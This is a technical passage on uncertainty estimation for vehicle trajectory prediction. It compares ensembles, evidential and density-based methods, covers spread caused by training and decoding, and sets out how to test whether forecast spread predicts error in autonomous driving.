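They tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, with three published predictors, LAformer, PGP and LaPred. A deep ensemble combined three separately trained models, either all of the same predictor or one of each. A dropout ensemble ran one trained model three times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. The table gives the correlation between total uncertainty and minADE over five candidates.

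| Predictor | One model | Dropout ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAformer | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| PGP | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| LaPred | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| One of each | – | – | 0.38 |

Even the best correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variance in error. For each predictor, the deep ensemble did best and the single model worst, although part of that gap may come from the different methods the ensembles and single models used to select candidates.

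The epistemic part of the uncertainty alone had correlations of 0.21 to 0.28, and adding it to the aleatoric part raised the correlation by at most 0.01 for LAformer and PGP. An ensemble of three LAformers reached 0.38 with its aleatoric part alone, compared with 0.26 for a single LAformer. So on familiar traffic, most of the ensemble's benefit came from averaging the members' entropies, and little came from measuring their disagreement. LaPred was the exception. The epistemic part of its deep ensemble had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the aleatoric part.

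An older method, Robust Imitative Planning, measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the ensemble members' log-likelihoods for the same future trajectory vary. Its correlations on the same ensembles were only 0.04 to 0.17.

Disagreement between models should matter more on unfamiliar inputs. Distelzweig and colleagues created such inputs by reversing the target vehicle's history, shuffling it, setting half of every vehicle's history to zero, or deleting three quarters of the lanes, and they also combined these changes. Errors rose in all cases, but the mixed ensemble, with one model of each type, lost less accuracy than the single models in every comparison. The correlation between uncertainty and error usually fell, though it rose for some changes. An uncertainty signal that works on ordinary traffic may therefore rank errors less well when the input is unfamiliar.

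The epistemic part was better at flagging altered data than at predicting error. Its median on altered scenes was above the upper quartile for the original scenes, except when half the history was missing. A threshold at that quartile would flag more than half of the altered scenes, but also a quarter of the original ones. The aleatoric part also rose on altered data, which it should not do if it measured only the drivers' freedom of choice. Some rise is legitimate when lanes are deleted, because that removes information.

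These changes resemble faulty perception more than unfamiliar roads. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) studied generalisation to other scenes in the INTERACTION dataset in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*. Their ensemble predicts a grid of probabilities for a vehicle's final position, and they measure uncertainty with entropy because variance depends on road geometry. A driver choosing between left and right faces the same decision at a fork as at a T-junction, but the variance is larger at the T-junction because the exits point further apart.

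High aleatoric uncertainty in their data came mainly from differences in driving behaviour and unknown intended directions. They linked epistemic uncertainty to speed, because a model trained on slow traffic must learn how behaviour changes with speed before it can handle fast traffic. They also warn that a predictor that adapts badly to new lane layouts will treat normal driving there as rare. High mutual information on a new street may therefore reflect the predictor's dependence on the streets it was trained on rather than unusual driving.

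### Evidential estimates

An ensemble multiplies the computation by the number of members, so several groups have tried to get both estimates from one run of one network. Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, do this with evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs a distribution over possible forecasts. They assume that each coordinate y of a future position is Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance σ²:

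y ~ N(μ, σ²)  μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)  σ² ~ Γ⁻¹(α, β)

The joint distribution of μ and σ² is called a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. For every coordinate at every time step, the network outputs its four parameters γ, ν, α and β. The estimates are then

aleatoric = β/(α − 1)  epistemic = β/((α − 1)ν)

The parameter ν acts like a count of past observations. The mean of ν measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/ν, so a large ν means the network has a lot of evidence about the mean of the car's predicted position.

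For the mode probabilities, the network outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities). If S is their sum, mode k has probability αₖ/S and the mode uncertainty is K/S. With two modes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give each mode a probability of 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.02 for the first pair and 1 for the second. In principle, this separates an ambiguous scene from an ignorant model, which a single ordinary forecast cannot do.

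Marvi and colleagues added these outputs to the HiVT predictor. On Argoverse 2, minADE fell from 1.06 m to 0.83 m, compared with 0.91 m for a deep ensemble. Each prediction took 5.6 ms, almost nine times faster than the methods that need repeated runs. The calibration error of the mode probabilities was 0.01.

These are good results for accuracy and speed, but they are weaker evidence about the uncertainty estimate. Marvi and colleagues score that estimate by the area under a retention curve, which falls when uncertainty ranks the errors better but also when all errors shrink. The area was 0.32 for the evidential model and 0.37 for HiVT. As a share of each model's minADE, it was 39% and 35%, so the evidential model's lower area came from its smaller errors. On Argoverse 1, the shares were 38% and 40%, a slight advantage for the evidential model.

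This test also does not check the separation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The score for each agent adds the two variances, averages them over the trajectory and the modes, and multiplies by K/S, so it could rank errors well even if the split between them were arbitrary. The formula does not include the distance between the modes.

The best evidence that the estimate reflects gaps in the model's knowledge comes from an experiment on choosing training data. Marvi and colleagues trained a model on half of Argoverse 2, then added another quarter of the dataset, choosing the scenes with the highest uncertainty. The final minADE was 0.81 m, compared with 0.85 m when the added quarter was random and 0.83 m when the model was trained on the whole dataset. If the high scores had marked only irreducible ambiguity, adding those scenes should have helped little. But choosing the scenes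 with the largest actual errors also gave 0.81 m, so the result may show only that hard scenes are useful for training.

### Objections to evidential uncertainty

The main objection is that each recording contains only one outcome, which can correct a predicted probability but cannot show how uncertain the model should be about that probability. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the losses proposed for such models do not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the argument to evidential regression. It concludes that no loss of this type seems to reward faithful estimates in the way that ordinary losses reward accurate probabilities, and that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, which influences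 the resulting estimate.

The regression loss of Marvi and colleagues shows the difficulty. Its main term is the likelihood of the observed position, which depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 3, the pairs β = 2, ν = 1 and β = 3.2, ν = 4 both make this expression equal to 4, so they fit any data equally well and give the same total variance of 2 m². But the first pair divides that variance into 1 m² aleatoric and 1 m² epistemic, and the second into 1.6 m² and 0.4 m².

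Only the regularising terms can determine which of the two pairs is learned. One is the penalty |y − γ|(2ν + α), which pushes ν down and so raises the epistemic share, most strongly where errors are large. Large errors can come from a driver's free choice or from an unfamiliar road, so the penalty does not separate the two causes. The other term pulls the output towards a prior with almost no evidence.

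The Dirichlet output has a related weakness. For given mode probabilities, the variance term in its loss keeps shrinking as S grows, so without a regulariser, training would increase S without limit on every training scene. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises theorems covering both cases from *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024). The common evidential regression loss has no unique optimum. The common classification loss leads to complete certainty without a regulariser. With a regulariser, some settings always give the wrong amount of uncertainty.

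One possible reply is that a gate needs only a ranking of scenes. Jürgens and colleagues describe evidential uncertainty as relative rather than absolute, and a relative score can still be useful. Marvi and colleagues found lower uncertainty where training-like scenes lay close together in the network's internal representation, as one would want from such a score. This reply is reasonable, but a threshold tuned for one trained model would have no meaning for another trained with different regularisation.

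Ensembles also depend on arbitrary choices, such as the number of members and how much they differ, but their disagreement is at least an observable fact about the models. Marvi and colleagues acknowledge research in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates correlate strongly, so methods meant to separate them may capture overlapping information. In practice, the sum of the two evidential terms is more reliable than the division between them.

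### Measuring familiarity instead of disagreement

In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via a Single Inference from a Single Model*, Suk and Kim (2025) left evidential regression out of their comparison because they regard it as a heuristic. Their system, UAMTP, takes its aleatoric and epistemic estimates from different parts of one network. For each of four time points up to two seconds ahead, it assigns probabilities to 25 classes of vehicle speed, each 1 m/s wide, and 71 classes of heading change, each 5° wide. The entropy of these probabilities is the aleatoric estimate.

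For the epistemic estimate, Suk and Kim ran 800,000 samples through the trained network, recorded the activity just before the output layer, and fitted one Gaussian per class. If a new input produces activity where these Gaussians have low density, the network was trained on few similar inputs. This method detects out-of-distribution inputs without comparing predictions from multiple models.

They trained the network in a downtown map of the CARLA simulator and used a motorway map as the unfamiliar environment. Suk and Kim report these AUROC scores (0.5 is chance), with run times for ten vehicles:

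| Method | Detecting wrong speed predictions | Detecting the unfamiliar map (speed) | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAMTP, one run | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.034 s |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.89 | 0.984 | 0.111 s |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 0.84 | 0.492 | 0.735 s |

The density estimate did slightly better than the ensemble at a third of the run time, and dropout could not detect the new map at all. But a motorway is an easy case because traffic there is faster and speed is one of the network's inputs, so a threshold on speed alone might find many of the unfamiliar scenes. The test does not show whether the method would detect an odd junction in a similar town.

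In the same experiments, the AUROC for detecting the new map from speed predictions was 0.984 with eight ensemble members but only 0.760 with four. Distelzweig and colleagues used three-member ensembles, so larger ones might have separated familiar from altered scenes more cleanly.

UAMTP also reverses the usual order by computing entropy before deciding how many candidates to output. It keeps one, two or three speed classes and as many heading classes at each of the four times. High epistemic uncertainty widens the predicted region without adding modes. For turning vehicles, minFDE was 1.11 m, compared with 1.28 m for the eight paths of an ensemble. This comparison favours UAMTP because best-of-K scores tend to improve with more candidates, and three classes at four times give 81 speed sequences and 81 heading sequences, or up to 6,561 candidate trajectories for one vehicle.

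### Spread that comes from training

The spread of predicted trajectories can come from ambiguity in the scene, gaps in the model's knowledge, or the way engineers train the model. When it comes from training, it is a poor measure of the other two.

Many predictors with a fixed number of candidates use winner-takes-all training, which corrects only the candidate nearest to the recorded path. DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, is one example. It starts from a set of anchors, typical paths found by clustering recorded driving, and learns to adjust each one to the scene. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionDriveV2*, give its loss as

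L = Σₖ [yₖ L_rec(τ̂ₖ, τ) + L_BCE(ŝₖ, yₖ)]

where τ̂ₖ is candidate k, τ is the recorded path, and ŝₖ is the candidate's score. The label yₖ is 1 for the anchor nearest the recorded path and 0 for all the others. Every candidate's score gets a correction, but only one candidate's shape does.

This rule produces spread even on a road with one sensible manoeuvre. Suppose a car going straight could end anywhere in a 12 m stretch of lane, with every position equally likely. The best K candidates end at the midpoints of K equal parts of that stretch. Their spread is 0 for K = 1, 3.0 m for K = 2 and 3.4 m for K = 6, although the scene is the same.

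Rare outcomes have a stronger effect. Suppose one driver in twenty turns and ends 25 m from the middle of the straight stretch. Giving the turn its own candidate removes about 31 m² of expected squared error, while a second candidate on the straight stretch would remove only about 9 m², so training with K = 2 favours a candidate for the turn. If a gate ignores the candidates' probabilities, the spread is 12.5 m, the same as if half the drivers turned. Weighting by probability lowers it to 5.4 m.

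Candidates that seldom win during training receive little correction and may be poor. DiffusionDrive's top-ranked candidate scored 93.5 on NAVSIM, but its top ten scored 75.3, so some of its spread consists of plans that a competent driver would not consider.

Diffusion planners without anchors often have the opposite fault, mode collapse, in which nearly all samples follow one path whatever the alternatives. Zou and colleagues measured diversity as the mean distance between candidates divided by their average distance from the start, on a scale that appears to go up to 100. On the same scenes, a plain diffusion planner scored 0.1 and DiffusionDrive scored 42.3, so changing only the planner changed the average spread by a factor of more than 400.

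Collapse also affects planners that use a language model to write a trajectory as a sequence of numbers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, sampled eight trajectories per scene from such a model after it had learned to imitate recorded driving. In four seconds, a car at 10 m/s covers 40 m, but the sampled positions at the end of that time were on average only 0.20 m apart.

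Chen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the recorded coordinate is 31.5, the loss penalises 31.4 as much as 21.4. This cannot be the whole explanation, since with unlimited data the same loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. But each recorded scene has only one future, which a large model can memorise. Chen and colleagues made their measurements on training scenes, where memorisation would be strongest.

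### Diversity before and after reinforcement learning

Many recent planners go through reinforcement learning after imitation. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of trajectories for a scene and scores each one. It then makes the better ones more likely, according to the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean R)/(standard deviation of R)

Normalizing scores within a group of sampled trajectories can remove a legitimate alternative. If going straight scores 0.92 and turning scores 0.90, and the group contains equal numbers of each, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial difference count as much as a large one, so repeated updates move probability from the turn to the straight path. If all the samples are already alike, their scores are equal and their advantages are zero, so training has no signal to restore the missing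 alternatives.

Zou and colleagues compare trajectories only with others from the same anchor, and give any trajectory that collides a fixed penalty. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues add safe synthetic paths to the training data for their planner, Curious-VLA, so that it proposes a wider range of trajectories. They then select scenes where the planner's attempts still vary in quality.

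| Planner | Training | Diversity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Imitation | 42.3 | Zou and colleagues |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 30.3 | Zou and colleagues |
| Curious-VLA | Imitation with added paths | 0.80 m | Chen and colleagues |
| Curious-VLA | The same, then reinforcement learning | 1.42 m | Chen and colleagues |

Reinforcement learning lowered diversity by 28% in DiffusionDriveV2 and raised it by 76% in Curious-VLA, and neither change is a fault. DiffusionDriveV2's top ten candidates scored 84.4, up from 75.3, so much of the lost spread probably came from bad plans. In Curious-VLA, the distance between the best candidate's endpoint and the real one fell from 1.08 m to 0.55 m. Because the spread changed while the traffic scenes did not, a threshold set before this stage of training would be wrong after it.

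Some training methods reward spread directly. *DIVER* (2025) adds a reward for dissimilarity between predicted trajectories to counter collapse. *MAPLE* (2026) rewards differences in behaviour between the planners that control other vehicles in its simulated traffic. Such rewards can produce useful alternatives, but the width of the forecast then depends partly on how heavily an engineer weights them.

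Adding more target paths does not always help the planner. In *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one planner on extra paths chosen for their high scores. Its NAVSIM score was 87.2 after imitation learning but fell to 85.8 after reinforcement learning, while the score of a planner trained only on recorded paths rose to 90.3. They attribute the fall to targets too far from what the planner would do by itself. When they kept only the extra paths close to the planner's own samples, the final score was 91.1.

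### Spread that comes from decoding

The settings used to produce a forecast can change its spread without retraining. In models that sample from a list of options, applying a temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.59 nats. At T = 2 the entropy is 1.04 nats.

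Diffusion planners have similar controls. DiffusionDriveV2 adds fresh noise at each refinement step during training but not during testing, so a spread measured in one setting does not apply to the other. Guidance, which steers the samples towards a goal such as the planned route, can also narrow the spread by suppressing alternatives. Engineers should record these settings with any spread values they log.

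### Finding the dominant cause

Engineers can identify the cause of a wide spread by changing one thing at a time and measuring the spread again. The checks that don't require retraining the model come first because they take less work.

1. **Repeat the forecast.** Run the same model on the same input 20 times with different random numbers. If the spread varies widely between runs, the gate needs more samples before it needs a better theory of uncertainty.
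2. **Measure the floor.** Collect scenes with one obvious outcome, such as a lone car on a straight road at steady speed. If the spread there is 5 m and the suspicious scene has 6 m, training or decoding accounts for most of it. The control scenes should match in speed and time horizon.
3. **Change the scene.** Close the side road in a simulator, or supply the oncoming car's indicator if the model can use it. A sharp fall in spread suggests that the model was responding to a real choice. If the spread barely moves when the alternative disappears, the scene was not what caused it.
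4. **Change K and the decoding settings.** For a sampling model this takes minutes, while a predictor with a fixed number of outputs needs retraining for each K. The values will change, but the order of the scenes should not. If scenes swap places, the signal depends on the design more than on the traffic.
5. **Change the seed.** Train at least five models that differ only in their random starting point and data order, and compute the mutual information for each scene. Four proved too few in one of Suk and Kim's tests, so it is worth checking whether the result changes as members are added. High mutual information points to epistemic uncertainty.
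6. **Change the training data.** Train one ensemble without roundabouts and another with them, then compare the two on roundabouts that neither has used. This is a more realistic test than shuffling a vehicle's history. If the mutual information falls once roundabouts are included, missing data caused it.

The last check can mislead anyone who looks only at spread. A model trained without examples of turning drivers may predict only trajectories that go straight. Its spread correctly increases once it learns about turns from more data. The ensemble members' estimates of how likely a turn is should still converge, so mutual information should fall even as the spread increases.

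These causes often occur together, so the engineer should run the checks on a few hundred scenes and compare effect sizes. If changing the scene affects the spread far more than changing the seed or K, the spread mostly reflects ambiguity, and a gate that calls a slower model may help little. If the seed matters most, the natural remedy is more training data or a better-trained model. If K or the temperature matters most, the spread mostly reflects how the designer set those values.

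## Testing whether spread rises with prediction error

A gate is useful only if scenes with a wide spread have larger errors than scenes with a narrow one. To test this, an engineer runs the predictor on recorded scenes that it did not train on and logs the spread and error for each. The engineer then sorts the scenes by spread and compares that order with a random order and with a perfect one, sorted by error. This tests only the order of the scenes, not calibration, which is whether a given spread, such as 10 m, corresponds to a particular error.

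### A worked example with ten scenes

The ten scenes below are invented. The error is the FDE of the most probable candidate, and the speed is that of the vehicle whose path the model predicts.

| Scene | Spread (m) | Error (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9.0 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 2.0 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 7.0 | 13 |
| D | 7 | 4.0 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| F | 5 | 1.0 | 8 |
| G | 4 | 3.0 | 5 |
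| H | 3 | 8.0 | 11 |
| I | 2 | 0.6 | 4 |
| J | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders. If dᵢ is the difference between scene i's place in the order by spread and its place in the order by error, then for n scenes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when the orders are random. The squared differences add up to 68, so ρ is 0.59. Scene B, a false alarm, contributes 25 of the 68, and scene H, a confident error, contributes 36. With only ten scenes, ρ would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

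Pearson's correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, is 0.54 here, but a few extreme errors can dominate it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), a paper on classifiers, prefers ranks because different methods put uncertainty on incomparable scales. It also warns that a very inaccurate model can produce a high rank correlation even when its uncertainty estimates have little practical value.

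An error-retention curve shows how much error the engineer could remove by replacing forecasts in order of spread. The engineer starts with the widest spread, replaces one forecast at a time with the recorded path, and recomputes the mean error over all ten scenes after each replacement. A replaced forecast has an error of zero.

| Forecasts kept | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
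| Sorted by spread | 4.0 m | 3.1 m | 2.9 m | 2.2 m | 1.3 m | 0.1 m |
| Random order (average) | 4.0 m | 3.6 m | 3.2 m | 2.8 m | 2.0 m | 0.8 m |
| Perfect order | 4.0 m | 3.1 m | 2.3 m | 1.6 m | 0.7 m | 0.1 m |

The area under the curve, or R-AUC, is 1.55 m for spread, 2.00 m for a random order and 1.15 m for the perfect one. Lower is better, and a random order always gives half the mean error. R-AUC also falls when the forecasts improve, so it is more useful as a share of the possible gain: (2.00 − 1.55)/(2.00 − 1.15) = 0.53. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023) applies the same formula at each point on the curve. With eight forecasts kept, spread achieves only 0.33 of the possible gain, because scene B is the second forecast removed.

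AUROC measures how well spread flags large errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen large-error scene has a wider spread than a randomly chosen small-error scene. If an error above 6 m counts as large, scenes A, C and H qualify. The large-error scene has the wider spread in 15 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. Raising the error limit to 7.5 m lowers the AUROC to 0.63, so a published AUROC means little without its error limit.

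AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a gate uses only one. If the car can run extra computation in three scenes out of ten, the gate catches the large errors in A and C and makes an unnecessary call in B. It would have to open in eight scenes to catch H. An engineer should therefore also report the share of large errors caught at the call rate the system can support.

### Choosing which error to predict

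Best-of-K errors such as minFDE are a poor target for this test because they can fall as spread rises. If a forecast has one candidate for each possible outcome, its minFDE is 0 however far apart the candidates are, so the test would count its wide spread as a false alarm. But if a planner relied on only one of those candidates, that candidate could still be far from the real path.

Weighting each candidate's error by its probability has the opposite problem. For any recorded endpoint y, the triangle inequality gives

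Σₖ pₖ ‖xₖ − y‖ ≥ D/2

where D is the mean pairwise distance between the candidates. For the oncoming car at the junction, D is 12.4 m, so the weighted error is at least 6.2 m whatever the driver does. Some correlation between spread and weighted error is therefore guaranteed by arithmetic, even for a model that knows nothing about traffic.

Using the error of the most probable candidate avoids both problems and suits a planner that relies mainly on that candidate. If the planner considers all the candidates, the engineer could report both this error and the weighted error.

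### Controlling for speed and horizon

Both error and spread grow with speed. In the worked example, sorting the scenes by speed alone, which is easier to measure than spread, gives a rank correlation of 0.79 with error, compared with 0.59 for spread. The partial rank correlation between spread and error, which removes the part that speed explains, is −0.21, so the positive correlation between spread and error in this example comes from speed.

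A fair test therefore needs a baseline that predicts error from speed alone. Spread should predict error better than this baseline or improve it when the two are combined. The engineer can also compare scenes within narrow speed ranges. Of the papers discussed below, the two with the fullest results, one on error-aligned training and the other on evidential prediction, don't report a speed-only baseline.

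The time horizon can create a correlation in the same way. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), total uncertainty grew at an increasing rate with the horizon for both an ensemble and dropout. Prediction errors also grow with the horizon. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) found that accuracy fell so much between three and eight seconds that learned predictors largely lost their advantage over assuming constant velocity.

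Suppose a test pools equal numbers of three-second and eight-second forecasts, and every eight-second forecast has both a wider spread and a larger error than every three-second one. The pooled rank correlation between spread and error will be about 0.75 even if spread is unrelated to error within each group. Reporting the correlation separately for each horizon avoids this problem.

Speed can also make a useful signal score badly. In the Argoverse 2 scenes that Marvi and colleagues inspected, uncertainty was highest in interactions, such as a pedestrian close to a vehicle that might or might not yield. Errors were highest mostly for fast vehicles going straight, where small deviations add up over a long distance. A test that measures error in metres would give their signal a lower score for missing these errors, even though the pedestrian matters more for planning. Dividing each error by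 a tolerance that depends on speed and direction, like Waymo's limits for a match, would reduce this effect.

### What one recorded future can show

A recording contains only one outcome, so even an ideal signal cannot reach a perfect score. If the oncoming car had a 50% chance of turning but went straight, a model that favoured going straight would have almost no error, and its wide spread would look like a false alarm.

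Suppose half the scenes have only one possible outcome, which the model predicts exactly, and the other half have two equally likely outcomes that are far apart. The most probable candidate will be wrong in half of the ambiguous scenes. A signal that separates the two kinds of scene perfectly still has an AUROC of only 0.83 for detecting wrong predictions, because it is just as high in the ambiguous scenes that turned out as predicted. The weak correlations that Distelzweig and colleagues found on nuScenes may partly reflect such chance outcomes.

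The recording also cannot show whether the other candidate trajectories were plausible. A left turn that a careful driver might have made and a left turn into a wall add the same amount to the spread. A map can rule out the turn into the wall, but judging whether the other turn was plausible requires many similar scenes, or a simulator in which the other driver can behave differently each time.

### The Shifts benchmark and error-aligned training

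*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) made retention curves a common test for vehicle prediction. Its benchmark has 600,000 scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each scene has five seconds of past motion and five seconds to predict. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. To include unfamiliar conditions, the final test combines more scenes like these with scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some with rain or snow.

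They tested two kinds of predictor, a behavioural-cloning network (BC) and a deep imitative model (DIM), alone and in ensembles of up to five. Each produced up to five trajectories. They calculated the uncertainty score from the probability the model assigned to its own trajectories, not from the distances between them, so the results are only indirect evidence about geometric spread.

On real traffic data, the single DIM had a lower minADE than the single BC model (0.80 m against 0.88 m) but a higher weighted ADE (1.62 m against 1.16 m). Malinin and colleagues suggest that DIM's forecasts vary more, which helps at least one of them land near the recorded path. This best-of-K effect puts DIM ahead of BC on minADE.

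Both models' scores ranked errors much better than chance, but they barely distinguished unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones. For the single BC model, weighted ADE was 27% higher in the shifted scenes than in the familiar ones, yet the AUROC for separating the two groups was only 0.53. The other configurations scored between 0.51 and 0.52 on the final test. A signal can therefore be useful for ranking errors within a mixed set of scenes but not for detecting that the car is in a new city.

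Malinin and colleagues also noted that their own metric, R-AUC, depends more on the model's accuracy than on its uncertainty when most errors are of similar size. They therefore added a curve based on whether each error is acceptably small, and a score for the point at which the system keeps 95% of its forecasts, which is closer to how a gate operates.

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, trained uncertainty to follow error directly. During training they sort predictions into four groups according to whether the error is low or high and whether the model is certain or uncertain. If n is the number of predictions in each group, their target is

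EaU = (n_low,certain + n_high,uncertain) / n_total

The added loss is the negative logarithm of a smooth version of this fraction. Simply counting predictions would give no gradient, so the smooth version weights each prediction by its error and certainty.

On Shifts data, the extra loss raised the Pearson correlation between BC's uncertainty and its error from 0.48 to 0.57, and raised the AUROC for using that uncertainty to detect errors above 1.6 m from 0.76 to 0.81. DIM improved slightly more. With or without the extra loss, the correlation was higher in shifted scenes than in familiar ones. By contrast, it usually fell in the scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues artificially altered.

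The BC result needs some caution because the baseline Kose and colleagues trained had a weighted ADE of 1.48 m, well above the 1.11 to 1.16 m in the original benchmark. Their DIM baseline was close to the original, so its improvement is better evidence. They too measured uncertainty by log-likelihood, and they showed the variance of the trajectories only in examples.

The ranking should not be judged alone, because one version of their loss made DIM better at ranking its errors but also made those errors larger. Without extra weight on accurate, certain predictions, its R-AUC fell from 0.41 to 0.34, but its weighted ADE rose from 1.47 m to 1.70 m. Tripling the weight on those predictions lowered R-AUC to 0.32 and weighted ADE to 1.40 m.

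### Results for newer predictors

Dividing R-AUC by the mean error removes the direct effect of model accuracy. A random order then gives 50%. The best possible score depends on how unevenly the errors are distributed, so the percentages are comparable only within one dataset.

| Test | Model | Weighted ADE | R-AUC | R-AUC / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinin and colleagues, Shifts | BC, single | 1.16 m | 0.29 | 25% |
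| | BC, ensemble of five | 1.08 m | 0.26 | 24% |
| Kose and colleagues, Shifts | DIM | 1.47 m | 0.41 | 28% |
| | DIM with the final error-aligned loss | 1.40 m | 0.32 | 23% |
| Marvi and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | HiVT, single | 2.91 m | 1.13 | 39% |
| | Dropout | 3.44 m | 1.30 | 38% |
| | Ensemble | 3.20 m | 1.19 | 37% |
| | Evidential, positions and modes | 2.98 m | 1.16 | 39% |
| | Network trained to predict the error | 2.91 m | 1.09 | 37% |

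On Argoverse 2, more elaborate uncertainty estimates did little to improve the ranking. The five methods are within two percentage points of one another, and even a separate network trained to predict HiVT's error did barely better than HiVT's own uncertainty. Most of the remaining error may be unpredictable from the input, or all five methods may be missing the same information.

Marvi and colleagues also had to correct for the number of candidates. Running dropout or an ensemble produced 30 trajectories per vehicle, which would have lowered minADE and its R-AUC automatically. They therefore clustered the trajectories and scored the cluster averages instead.

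Such processing can damage the signal. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports promising results with ensembles of Trajectron++, an established predictor, but had to adapt the method for PGP, which samples many paths and then clusters them. Clustering all the ensemble members' outputs together improved both prediction and failure detection over a single model. A test of spread should therefore use the same sampling and clustering as the car.

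Learning to predict error helped more in a study of players' movements in basketball, football and soccer. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) reports median rank correlations with error of 0.32 to 0.41 for a diffusion model's average uncertainty and 0.58 to 0.79 for a learned error score. However, that score ranks the futures generated for a single scene, while a gate has to rank scenes against each other.

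### Whether displacement is the right target

All these tests assume that a plan or forecast far from the recorded path is bad. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found the reverse for ego plans. They ran VaVAM, an end-to-end planner, in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM and measured the average distance between each plan and the human driver's path. The median was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes the car completed.

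A signal that predicted displacement perfectly would therefore have tended to rate the collision episodes as safer. The comparison does not match episodes by scene, so some of the gap may come from collisions happening in slower or denser traffic, where all displacements are smaller.

Their second experiment avoids that problem by changing the plans but not the planner. It smooths the points between the car's recent path and the plan's endpoint without moving the endpoint. When the original and smoothed plans were compared at the same moments, their average distance from the human path differed by only 3 cm. Smoothing reduced the distance for VaVAM and increased it for another planner, UniAD. On the nuScenes scenes, VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 and UniAD's from 27.8 to 37.3. Before smoothing, 44% of VaVAM's planned points exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning,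 and afterwards none did.

Much of the HUGSIM gain came from higher comfort scores. On the full test set, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its no-collision score rose only from 52 to 54. The method also helped in AlpaSim, a simulator whose score does not include comfort. With the default controller, at-fault collisions there fell from 18.0% to 15.2% of scenes.

A spread computed only at the endpoint would miss the part of VaVAM's plans that most often overlapped another road user. The share of planned points with an overlap was 1.2% at the first point, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the endpoint.

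Comparisons between planners also show that displacement error is an unreliable guide to driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, although the values in its table give −0.14. With seven planners, neither is distinguishable from zero. For NAVSIM's composite score, which checks a plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, the correlation was 0.90 across eight planners. That is encouraging for scores based on a plan's consequences, but a metric that ranks planners correctly may not rank scenes correctly for one planner.

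Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, retrained a planner called PlanTF on new driving data in 12 runs. The final model had a better ADE than the original in six runs but a worse closed-loop score in all 12. The changes in ADE and in closed-loop score still ranked the runs similarly, so ADE was of some use for comparing updates. It was mainly unreliable for judging whether an update improved the planner at all.

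*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests to the situations each covers. An open-loop test checks the plan in situations the human driver reached, while a closed-loop test checks it in situations the planner creates, where a small early deviation can grow into a collision.

### Closed-loop outcomes to test against

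For a gate that protects the ego vehicle, the better test is whether a wide spread comes before bad driving. The engineer logs the spread at each moment of a closed-loop run and records what happens in the next few seconds.

| Outcome | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Yes or no | Rare for a good planner |
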